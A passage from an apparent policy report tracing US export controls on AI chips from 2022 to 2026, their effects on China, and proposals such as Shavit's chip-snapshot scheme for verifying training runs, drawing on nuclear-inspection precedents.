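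Their careers explain how detailed knowledge of the chip supply chain reached the people who set policy, but not why the government departed from CSET's published advice. One likely reason is that the goal had changed. The 2021 commission on AI had asked for a lead of at least two generations in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible. Unlike keeping China dependent on American chips, that goal did not require the United States to keep selling them to China.

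BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rules, gives military reasons for the controls, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and autonomous military systems, and also cites the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It does not include AI accidents, the safety researchers' main worry, among its reasons.

### The limits on chips

A chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded two limits at once. The first concerned its speed:

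score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

The limit was 4,800 on a score that BIS later named "total processing performance" (TPP). The score multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which removes the precision problem that Brundage and colleagues had described. An H100, for example, scores about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

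The other limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives it as 600 gigabytes per second across all connections except those to ordinary memory. This speed matters for training because thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly combine their results. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, which exceeded the first limit by 4%. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, just enough to meet the second.

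BIS would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial. It also required a licence for many items bound for any Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. Roughly 5,100 A100s would reach that speed.

### Foreign goods, factories and people

BIS extended the method of its 2020 Huawei rule to AI chips. A foreign-made chip now fell under American rules if it exceeded the limits, was going to China, and was made with American software, technology or equipment, as almost all advanced chips are. A company based in China also needed an American licence to send its own design for an advanced AI chip to a factory abroad if it had used certain American software to create the design.

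BIS applied a broader version of the foreign-goods rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and seven national supercomputing centres, among them the Wuxi centre that houses the TaihuLight computer.

The rules on manufacturing worked in three ways:

- Certain chipmaking machines needed a licence for any buyer in China.
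- Any American item at all, however ordinary, needed a licence if the seller knew that it was for a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For processors this meant the 16 or 14 nm node and anything newer, and BIS set separate limits for two kinds of memory.
- "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, needed a licence to ship, service or help supply even wholly foreign equipment to such a factory.

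The last of these took effect within five days. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American suppliers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories. Fujian Jinhua's new factory had quickly come to a halt in 2018 after such engineers left.

BIS asked for public comments only after it issued the rules. It made some allowances for foreign companies. Factories in China with owners from the United States or friendly countries could get case-by-case review, and foreign firms that assembled or tested chips in China for customers elsewhere had until April 2023 to adjust. Companies had sent BIS more than 100 questions by the time Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, publicly briefed them on the rules.

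### How the rules compared with CSET's advice

| Subject | CSET's advice, 2019–2021 | The rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Equipment first, chips last | Both at once |
| Who may buy chips | Private companies for peaceful uses, but not the military, the state or supercomputing centres | Nobody in China without a licence, if the chip exceeds both limits |
| Factories covered | Khan and Flynn: 45 nm and newer. Khan later: 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer | 16/14 nm and newer |
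| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | The United States acted alone |
| Foreign-made goods | Use such rules only for major security risks | Broad use |
| Cloud computing | Check large customers and require licences | No general rule |

The rules matched the advice most closely on equipment. BIS chose one of the thresholds that Khan had analysed but disregarded his warning about acting alone, at least at first. The Japanese controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September 2023, so Chinese factories had most of a year to buy Japanese and Dutch machines of kinds that American companies could no longer sell them.

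BIS wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, makes it harder to tell which goods are for military use. This answered CSET's case for selling chips to civilians. If officials cannot monitor buyers as Khan's plan required, a ban based on the type of chip is easier to enforce than one based on the type of customer. But the ban also gave every Chinese technology company a reason to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, as Matheny had predicted in 2019.

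BIS expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year, 1,600 from the new chip categories and 50 from the new equipment category.

### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

The October 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could comply by reducing just one of them. It announced the A800 a month after the rules and the H800 in early 2023. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and the same 16-bit computing speed. For about a year, Chinese companies could buy them without a licence.

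BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the limit on links. Under the new rules any chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence, and BIS added a measure of "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones that each stayed below the limit. Export Compliance Daily reports the thresholds of a second, lower category, which covered chips with:

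- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

BIS explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the package as an effort to close loopholes and mentions press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. The package also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China.

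Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. Its die area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density (TPP divided by die area) is about 2.9. The chip therefore fell 32 points below the first test's TPP threshold of 2,400 and about 0.3 below the second test's density threshold of 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rules | Under the 2023 rules |
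|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's speed for training, but it reads its memory faster. During inference, when a language model answers requests, the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The 2023 rules therefore still let China buy a good chip for inference, shortly before reasoning models made inference much more important. In December 2024, BIS began to restrict exports of the fast memory itself and added restrictions on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and 140 more organisations.

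### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. Most companies had until 15 May to comply. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the goal was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions.

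The framework required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. BIS limited most other countries to 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though some data centres and smaller orders were exempt. BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, but only the unpublished weights of the most compute-intensive models. This was the closest that American export policy has come to the safety researchers' idea of compute governance, because it gave countries access to chips in return for meeting security standards and protected model weights as well as hardware.

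Chipmakers and several friendly governments objected to limits on countries that were not adversaries. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS also warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American law.

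The promised rescission took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that BIS should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

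Meanwhile, companies could not tell which older rules still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into another part of the regulations, so some exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. In mid-2026 BIS replied that it still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The question mattered because Chinese companies were using American chips in data centres across Southeast Asia.

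### From denial to case-by-case review

The Trump administration at first tightened the rules for China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there, because of the chip's memory and interconnect speeds. Three months later it said Nvidia could resume sales (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told the president that it was better to have China depend on American-designed chips than go without them. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested the reversal in a letter to the commerce secretary.

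On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) traces the rule of 15 January 2026 to this announcement. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, gave the official reason, which was that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

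BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limits fit AMD's MI325X closely, since it has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000. To qualify, a seller must show that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States, which rules out new models made for China
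- sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need
- China and Macau together will receive no more than half as many units as American customers
- the buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from every shipment in the United States

In 2022, licence reviewers considered what a chip might do for the Chinese military. Most of these conditions instead protect American buyers from shortages and keep China's supply below America's. The cap is loose, though. If American customers received 400,000 H200s, China could receive 200,000, about a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using to train the model that made it famous.

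Hardly any H200 chips have reached China. Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve sales faster, according to sources cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026; Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Chinese regulators had also become an obstacle to chip sales, having discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

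### The rules in December 2026

The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 was the first general control on cloud computing, almost six years after Khan proposed one. It applies when a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. At half their peak speed, that many H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the limit allows a good deal of research but not a frontier training run.

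The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading a large job over several small data centres. The limit also applies if an operator changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

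BIS used the same rule to rescind most of the Diffusion Rule and to add licence requirements for five countries from which chips might reach China. With these changes, the main rules for AI chips are as follows:

| Sale | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Controlled chips up to the H200's class, from the United States to buyers in China | Case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| More powerful chips to China | Presumption of denial |
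| Controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Presumption of denial |
| Chips for a data centre anywhere that serves Chinese companies above 12 million TPP | Licence required |
| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, with an exception for American-owned buyers |

The policy may not last, because the government is divided over it. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the NSC. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes an open dispute between the treasury and commerce secretaries over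 Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House has passed a bill to put remote access under export control. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences for China and making allies match American limits on equipment.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to offer it to foreign customers over the internet. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The draft is aimed partly at software and know-how, which Matheny had thought too easy to copy for export controls to work.

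### Whether China could replace the equipment

CSET's researchers had predicted that China would find it very hard to make its own versions of the most advanced chipmaking machines. So far they have been right about the most important one, ASML's EUV machine. By the end of 2025, a Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype that produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028.

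China could still do more with older machines than many people expected. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made at 7 nm, two generations beyond the 14 nm limit in the American rules. SMIC used ArF immersion machines from ASML, which China could still buy. Khan and Flynn had warned of this gap in 2020. The chip therefore strongly suggests that delaying controls on foreign equipment made them less effective, though it is little evidence of whether China can replace that equipment.

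China also used the delay to stockpile chipmaking equipment. It spent about $50 billion on equipment in 2024, more than any other country, mostly for older nodes that the rules do not cover. Khan and Flynn's projection of how far China's capacity would fall has never been properly tested, because it assumed broader controls, covering 45 nm and below.

The best evidence that the equipment controls still limit chip production in China is that Huawei cannot make enough chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei announced new chips at its annual conference in September 2026 and brought some dates on its roadmap forward, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Older lithography machines have to process each wafer more times to print the smallest features, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Fast memory is also scarce in China, so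 lithography may not be the only cause of the shortage.

### Whether chip controls sped up import substitution

Matheny also predicted that restricting chips would help their Chinese competitors, and sales have moved in that direction. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), from the opinion newsletter The Dossier, puts Huawei's revenue from AI chips at $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese products to take 90% of that market.

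However, market share is a poor measure of production. Nvidia now makes almost no legal sales of AI chips to China, so Huawei could lead the market there with a small output. Nvidia's total sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, when it could still sell the H20, compared with the $12 billion expected for Huawei in 2026. The gap is far larger outside China. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $51 billion in the three months to October 2025, almost seven times what Huawei's AI chips earned in all of 2025.

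Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes are less reliable. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Dividing the $7.5 billion in revenue by that number gives $37,500 a chip, which is more than Nvidia usually charged for an H100, so either Kessler's figure was too low or the revenue includes complete servers. Some of the chips also contained silicon that TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei through an intermediary until 2024, so sales of those chips are evidence of evasion rather than import substitution.

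Quality is improving on a similar delay. In 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960, a chip with a TPP of about 16,000, almost the same as the H100's, in late 2027. Peddie reports that the training version will now arrive three quarters of a year early. If it meets the original specification, Huawei will match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 2022 chip in early 2027. According to the Irish Times article *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei wants every AI model to run on Ascend. That would remove another reason to prefer Nvidia, whose software most developers know.

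It is uncertain how much of this the American controls caused. China had set out to replace foreign chips in 2014 and, as CNAS (2023) pointed out, spent more on importing chips than on oil, so it would have supported Huawei in any case. But before 2022, private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to help, because Nvidia's chips were better and easy to buy. The controls gave them a reason, and since 2025 the Chinese government has added its own pressure. Matheny was therefore right about the direction of the effect. He had also argued that restricting equipment would slow China's effort to replace foreign chips, and Huawei's shortages suggest that it has.

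### Whether less compute held back Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. Both performed nearly as well as the best American models then available to the public. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, at a cost of $5.6 million. Many people concluded from this that the controls had failed.

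The reported numbers are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 9.9 × 10^24 operations in the time DeepSeek reported. The training run used an estimated 3.3 × 10^24, which implies a utilisation of 33%, the figure OpenAI had assumed in 2018. That is about a sixth of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which was by then almost two years old. The $5.6 million covers only the final run and excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

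DeepSeek had bought the H800 while that was still legal, so V3 is evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rules more than about what a Chinese company can do without American chips. It also shows how little the slower links achieved. To work around them, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication, and overlapped calculation with data transfer. Time treated V3 as a sign that smuggled chips were also in use, which would point to weak enforcement rather than a lack of need for chips.

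DeepSeek's own statements support the forecast that compute would be a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been one. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading commercial models because it had used less training compute. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 150 times as much compute as V3.

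Chinese companies nevertheless make the best downloadable models, and in late 2026 these are some months behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. That is smaller than a 150-fold difference in training compute would suggest. Better algorithms explain part of this, and repeating a result is easier than getting it first. Test scores also don't measure other effects of having few chips, such as fewer experiments and less capacity to serve customers.

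### Whether the controls worked or backfired

People who think the controls worked compare China's position with what it would have been if it could buy chips freely. Chinese companies had the money and engineers to build very large data centres, and without the controls they could have filled them with the same chips as their American competitors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* makes the military case, noting that the Pentagon's existing computers proved completely unsuited to its first large AI project. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 study of training compute and now runs Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chhabra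 later joined Anthropic too.

On this view the failures came from gaps and delays. Nvidia sold the H800 for months before BIS acted, and ASML sold lithography machines for longer. In a study of Biden's China policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reached a related conclusion, that the government's ability to carry out a long-term strategy had been more of a problem than its tools and resources.

Critics such as Huang reply that the controls gave Huawei a protected market, with customers who would never otherwise have chosen it, and deprived American companies of revenue that would have paid for research. They also point out that China retaliated. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), it restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which American industry needs and which are a chokepoint that China controls. Huang has a large financial interest in this argument,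 but CSET made essentially the same one in 2019 and 2020 when it advised against a broad chip ban.

The critics' claim is weaker for equipment. Huawei's shortage suggests that China cannot yet make good chips in quantity. Allowing China to buy chips would relieve that shortage, while Huawei would continue to grow because Chinese rules favour domestic products. The American government approved sales of the H200 but very few crossed the border, which supports this last point.

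Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The controls have reduced China's access to compute every year since 2022, while the benefit to Chinese chipmakers will grow over a decade or more. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI within a few years can accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now. The same trade looks much worse to someone who expects a long competition, because China's chip industry will outlast the lead.

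## Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design for verifying training runs

The October 2022 export controls determined who could buy AI chips, but they gave officials no way to check what owners did with them. Five months later, Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one. Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, wanted developers to be able to prove to a government that their chips had not taken part in a large training run that broke agreed rules. They would not have to reveal their models or data. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.)

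The rules could concern anything a record of training would show, such as the total compute, whether the data included code for breaking into computers, or how well the finished model scored on a particular test. Two governments could also use the system to check each other. Shavit suggested that if the United States and China agreed on permitted uses of restricted chips and could verify compliance, they might avoid or reverse export bans.

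### Monitoring without inspections

Earlier proposals were less intrusive. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no steady supply of information about it. They wanted governments to run permanent measurement programmes, beginning with small pilot projects. Officials would test commercial products for bias, follow scores on standard benchmarks and track which areas of research were growing. Compute was one input to watch, along with talent, data and funding. Officials could estimate compute use from published papers, as OpenAI had done in 2018, and learn which groups could afford the largest experiments.

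Whittlestone and Clark explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. This made their proposal easier to adopt, but it would have left governments dependent on what developers chose to publish, and the leading laboratories have since published much less. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware as a minimum. Even if reports were mandatory, officials would not know whether they were true. Shavit designed a system for cases in which officials could not trust a developer's claims, including when the developer was a foreign government.

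### How the design works

Governments would need to know how many AI chips exist and who owns them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14 nm node or below. An international group of governments could therefore count chips at these factories, follow them through packaging and keep a directory of owners. Owners would report any chips they sold or lost.

Each chip would keep a record of its own work. In a large training run, every chip holds some of the model's weights, which change during training. At random moments, the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) would pause the chip, save a copy of those weights and compute a short fingerprint of the copy. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. The owner would keep the copy, while the fingerprint would stay on the chip or go to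 a server that the inspectors trust. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but it prevents the owner from later substituting a different copy.

The chip would run only firmware that its manufacturer had signed, so the owner could not install a version that kept no records. Nvidia had already used a similar method to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs.

A snapshot is just a list of millions or billions of numbers, so inspectors could not tell from it how the developer had trained the model. The developer would therefore also keep a transcript of every run, with the training code and settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. Anyone who starts from one of these copies and repeats the recorded steps should arrive at the next one, apart from small differences that the hardware introduces. Inspectors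 would repeat a few stretches of the run, because repeating all of it would cost as much as the original. They would accept a stretch if

distance between recomputed and recorded weights < a small tolerance

Shavit adapted this test from "Proof of Learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove they had trained a model themselves.

To protect trade secrets, the developer would at first hand over only fingerprints of the transcript. The recomputation would take place on a separate cluster that both sides trusted, with no outside connection. The developer would load the real data there, the cluster would confirm that they matched the fingerprints, and inspectors would learn only whether the run had passed. Inspectors could also use the cluster to test whether the finished model complied with the rules.

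Inspectors would also choose chips at random from the directory and examine them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, in case the owner had secretly sold the original, then read its stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. Remote reports would be enough for most companies, but a hostile government could probably fake them by attacking its own chips. Most such attacks leave physical damage that inspectors could look for.

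### How many chips inspectors would examine

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because a large training run uses many chips and they need to find only one of them. Suppose that 1% of the chips in a large stock took part in an undeclared run, and inspectors examine 300 at random. Each chip they pick has a 99% chance of being uninvolved, so the chance that they pick at least one involved chip is

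1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the size of the stock. In a stock of 100,000 H100s, 1% is 1,000 chips, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at half their peak speed. In a stock of 10 million, the same 1,000 chips would be 0.01% of the total, and inspectors would have to examine about 30,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one of them.

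A chip used in the run provides evidence only if it saved a snapshot during the run. Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips would have at least one after 30 days. Accounting for the chips without one lowers the chance of success in the example from 95% to 94%. To have a 90% chance of finding an incriminating snapshot, inspectors need to examine about 2.3 ÷ q chips, where q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds one.

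Shavit calculated the number of inspections a year for training runs of different sizes, assuming that each run lasted a year and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end:

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, stock of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
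| PaLM, a Google language model | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Hypothetical model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The system is practical for the largest training runs but useless for small ones. Shavit also showed that changing the number of chips would do little to help a developer avoid detection. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection, and using fewer for longer lowers it by less than 5%. However, a snapshot is evidence of a violation only if the model had already passed the legal limit when the chip saved the snapshot. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs of at least twice the limit, and to catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to plan for half the limit.

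Several companies might also each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, especially if their government told them to, so an international inspectorate would have to treat all the world's chips as a single pool. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would then require 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021.

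That comparison holds only for a given level of global computing capacity, because the number of inspections rises in proportion to it. If the limit stayed at 10^25 FLOP, two more years of growth at Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold a year would raise the number of inspectors needed from 232 to about 2,500. If governments raised the limit as fast as capacity grew, that number would not change, but the system would gradually stop covering models trained with around 10^25 FLOP.

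### What the design proves and what did not yet exist

If every part of the design worked, a government could conclude, with a probability it had chosen in advance, that none of the monitored chips had been used in a large training run that broke the rules. It would learn nothing about small models, or about what people did with a model after training. Someone could copy the weights of a forbidden model and run it on gaming GPUs. Shavit excluded personal computers because monitoring them would require unacceptable surveillance of ordinary people.

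In 2023 there was no reliable way to detect a forged transcript. Researchers had already fooled the original Proof of Learning method, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, a developer who knows the model's true history and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the training run itself. Shavit proposed some partial defences. For example, requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce would stop developers from passing off one long run as several short ones.

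A verifier could also require developers to commit to their training data before they start, when they do not yet know which weights the chips will record. This does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own data during training. The gap has become more important since 2023 because developers rely on reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

Inspectors also had no dependable way to distinguish training from other work. Scientists use the same chips for calculations such as climate simulations, which leave no model weights to record. Shavit accepted that owners would have to exempt some chips until someone solved this problem, and that the guarantee would cover only the chips they chose to include. This is a serious weakness, since a developer who wanted to cheat would use the exempt chips.

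Companies had also bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Every year of delay adds to that stock, although the oldest chips matter less as new ones become faster.

The cost was also unknown. Taking snapshots would slow the chips, developers would have to store enormous transcripts, and the trusted clusters would need compute of their own. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase, but did not know which was closer to the actual figure. He presented the paper as a list of problems that, if solved, would make the system possible. The sampling calculation is the most secure part of the paper, but it assumes that inspectors can tell when a chip has been used in a forbidden run, which depends on solving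 the harder problems.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether states would accept inspections of this kind. Baker reviewed agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, to limit American and Russian arsenals, and to ban nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. For example, a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

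Weaker inspection systems have failed. Under the IAEA's original agreements, inspectors checked the nuclear sites that a country declared, and no country is known to have tried to divert a significant amount of material from one. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret sites instead. Iraq hid its weapons programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited, and other countries learned how advanced it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries then accepted stronger agreements that let inspectors visit suspected sites almost anywhere. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with these stronger agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

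Shavit's system would probably face the same problem. Random inspections make it risky to misuse a chip listed in the directory, so a government that wanted to cheat would try to obtain unlisted chips. AI chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that very large training runs may not need to stay at one detectable site, and recommends cluster registration, chip tracking and whistleblowing as remedies.

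Baker was nevertheless cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those states had managed with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under a later treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads beneath soft covers that hid the design. Baker also found that every strong nuclear verification system had grown out of a weaker one, and recommended starting with a limited system for AI that governments could extend when they had the political will.

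Baker also called for developing a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Shavit had left this problem unsolved, and Baker relied largely on Shavit's paper for evidence that it could be solved. Baker's history is therefore good evidence that rival states can accept intrusive inspections, but it adds little evidence on whether chip inspections would work. Baker thought states were probably less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, at least until they took the risks of AI more seriously.

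### Which functions are ready

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers also wanted to build rules into chips, but planned to use them first for export controls. A security module would stop a chip from working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, who could refuse to renew it for smuggled chips. Governments could later use the same hardware to verify the size of a training run or the data used in it. The three researchers argued that such chips would make broad export bans less necessary. They suggested that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers better access to foreign markets in return for developing them.

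They found that many of the necessary features were already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. They estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure such features against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They proposed starting with licences in firmware, then making chips that show signs of tampering, and eventually chips that resist it. Shavit's inspections would need chips that at least show signs of tampering.

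O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip or its firmware that helps verify or enforce a rule. They examined using these mechanisms to verify what a chip computed, verify how many chips a cluster links together, check a chip's location, and license its use. They listed open problems for all four uses, including protection against tampering, privacy, cost and the variety of chips and networks in use. Because new hardware takes years to reach the market, they wanted research to begin before governments had decided whether the hardware was needed.

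The most detailed assessment is Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. It rated the simple and demanding versions of some mechanisms differently.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, physical inspections, recognising AI training when the operator cooperates |
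| Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches, attestation that can withstand a hostile government |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

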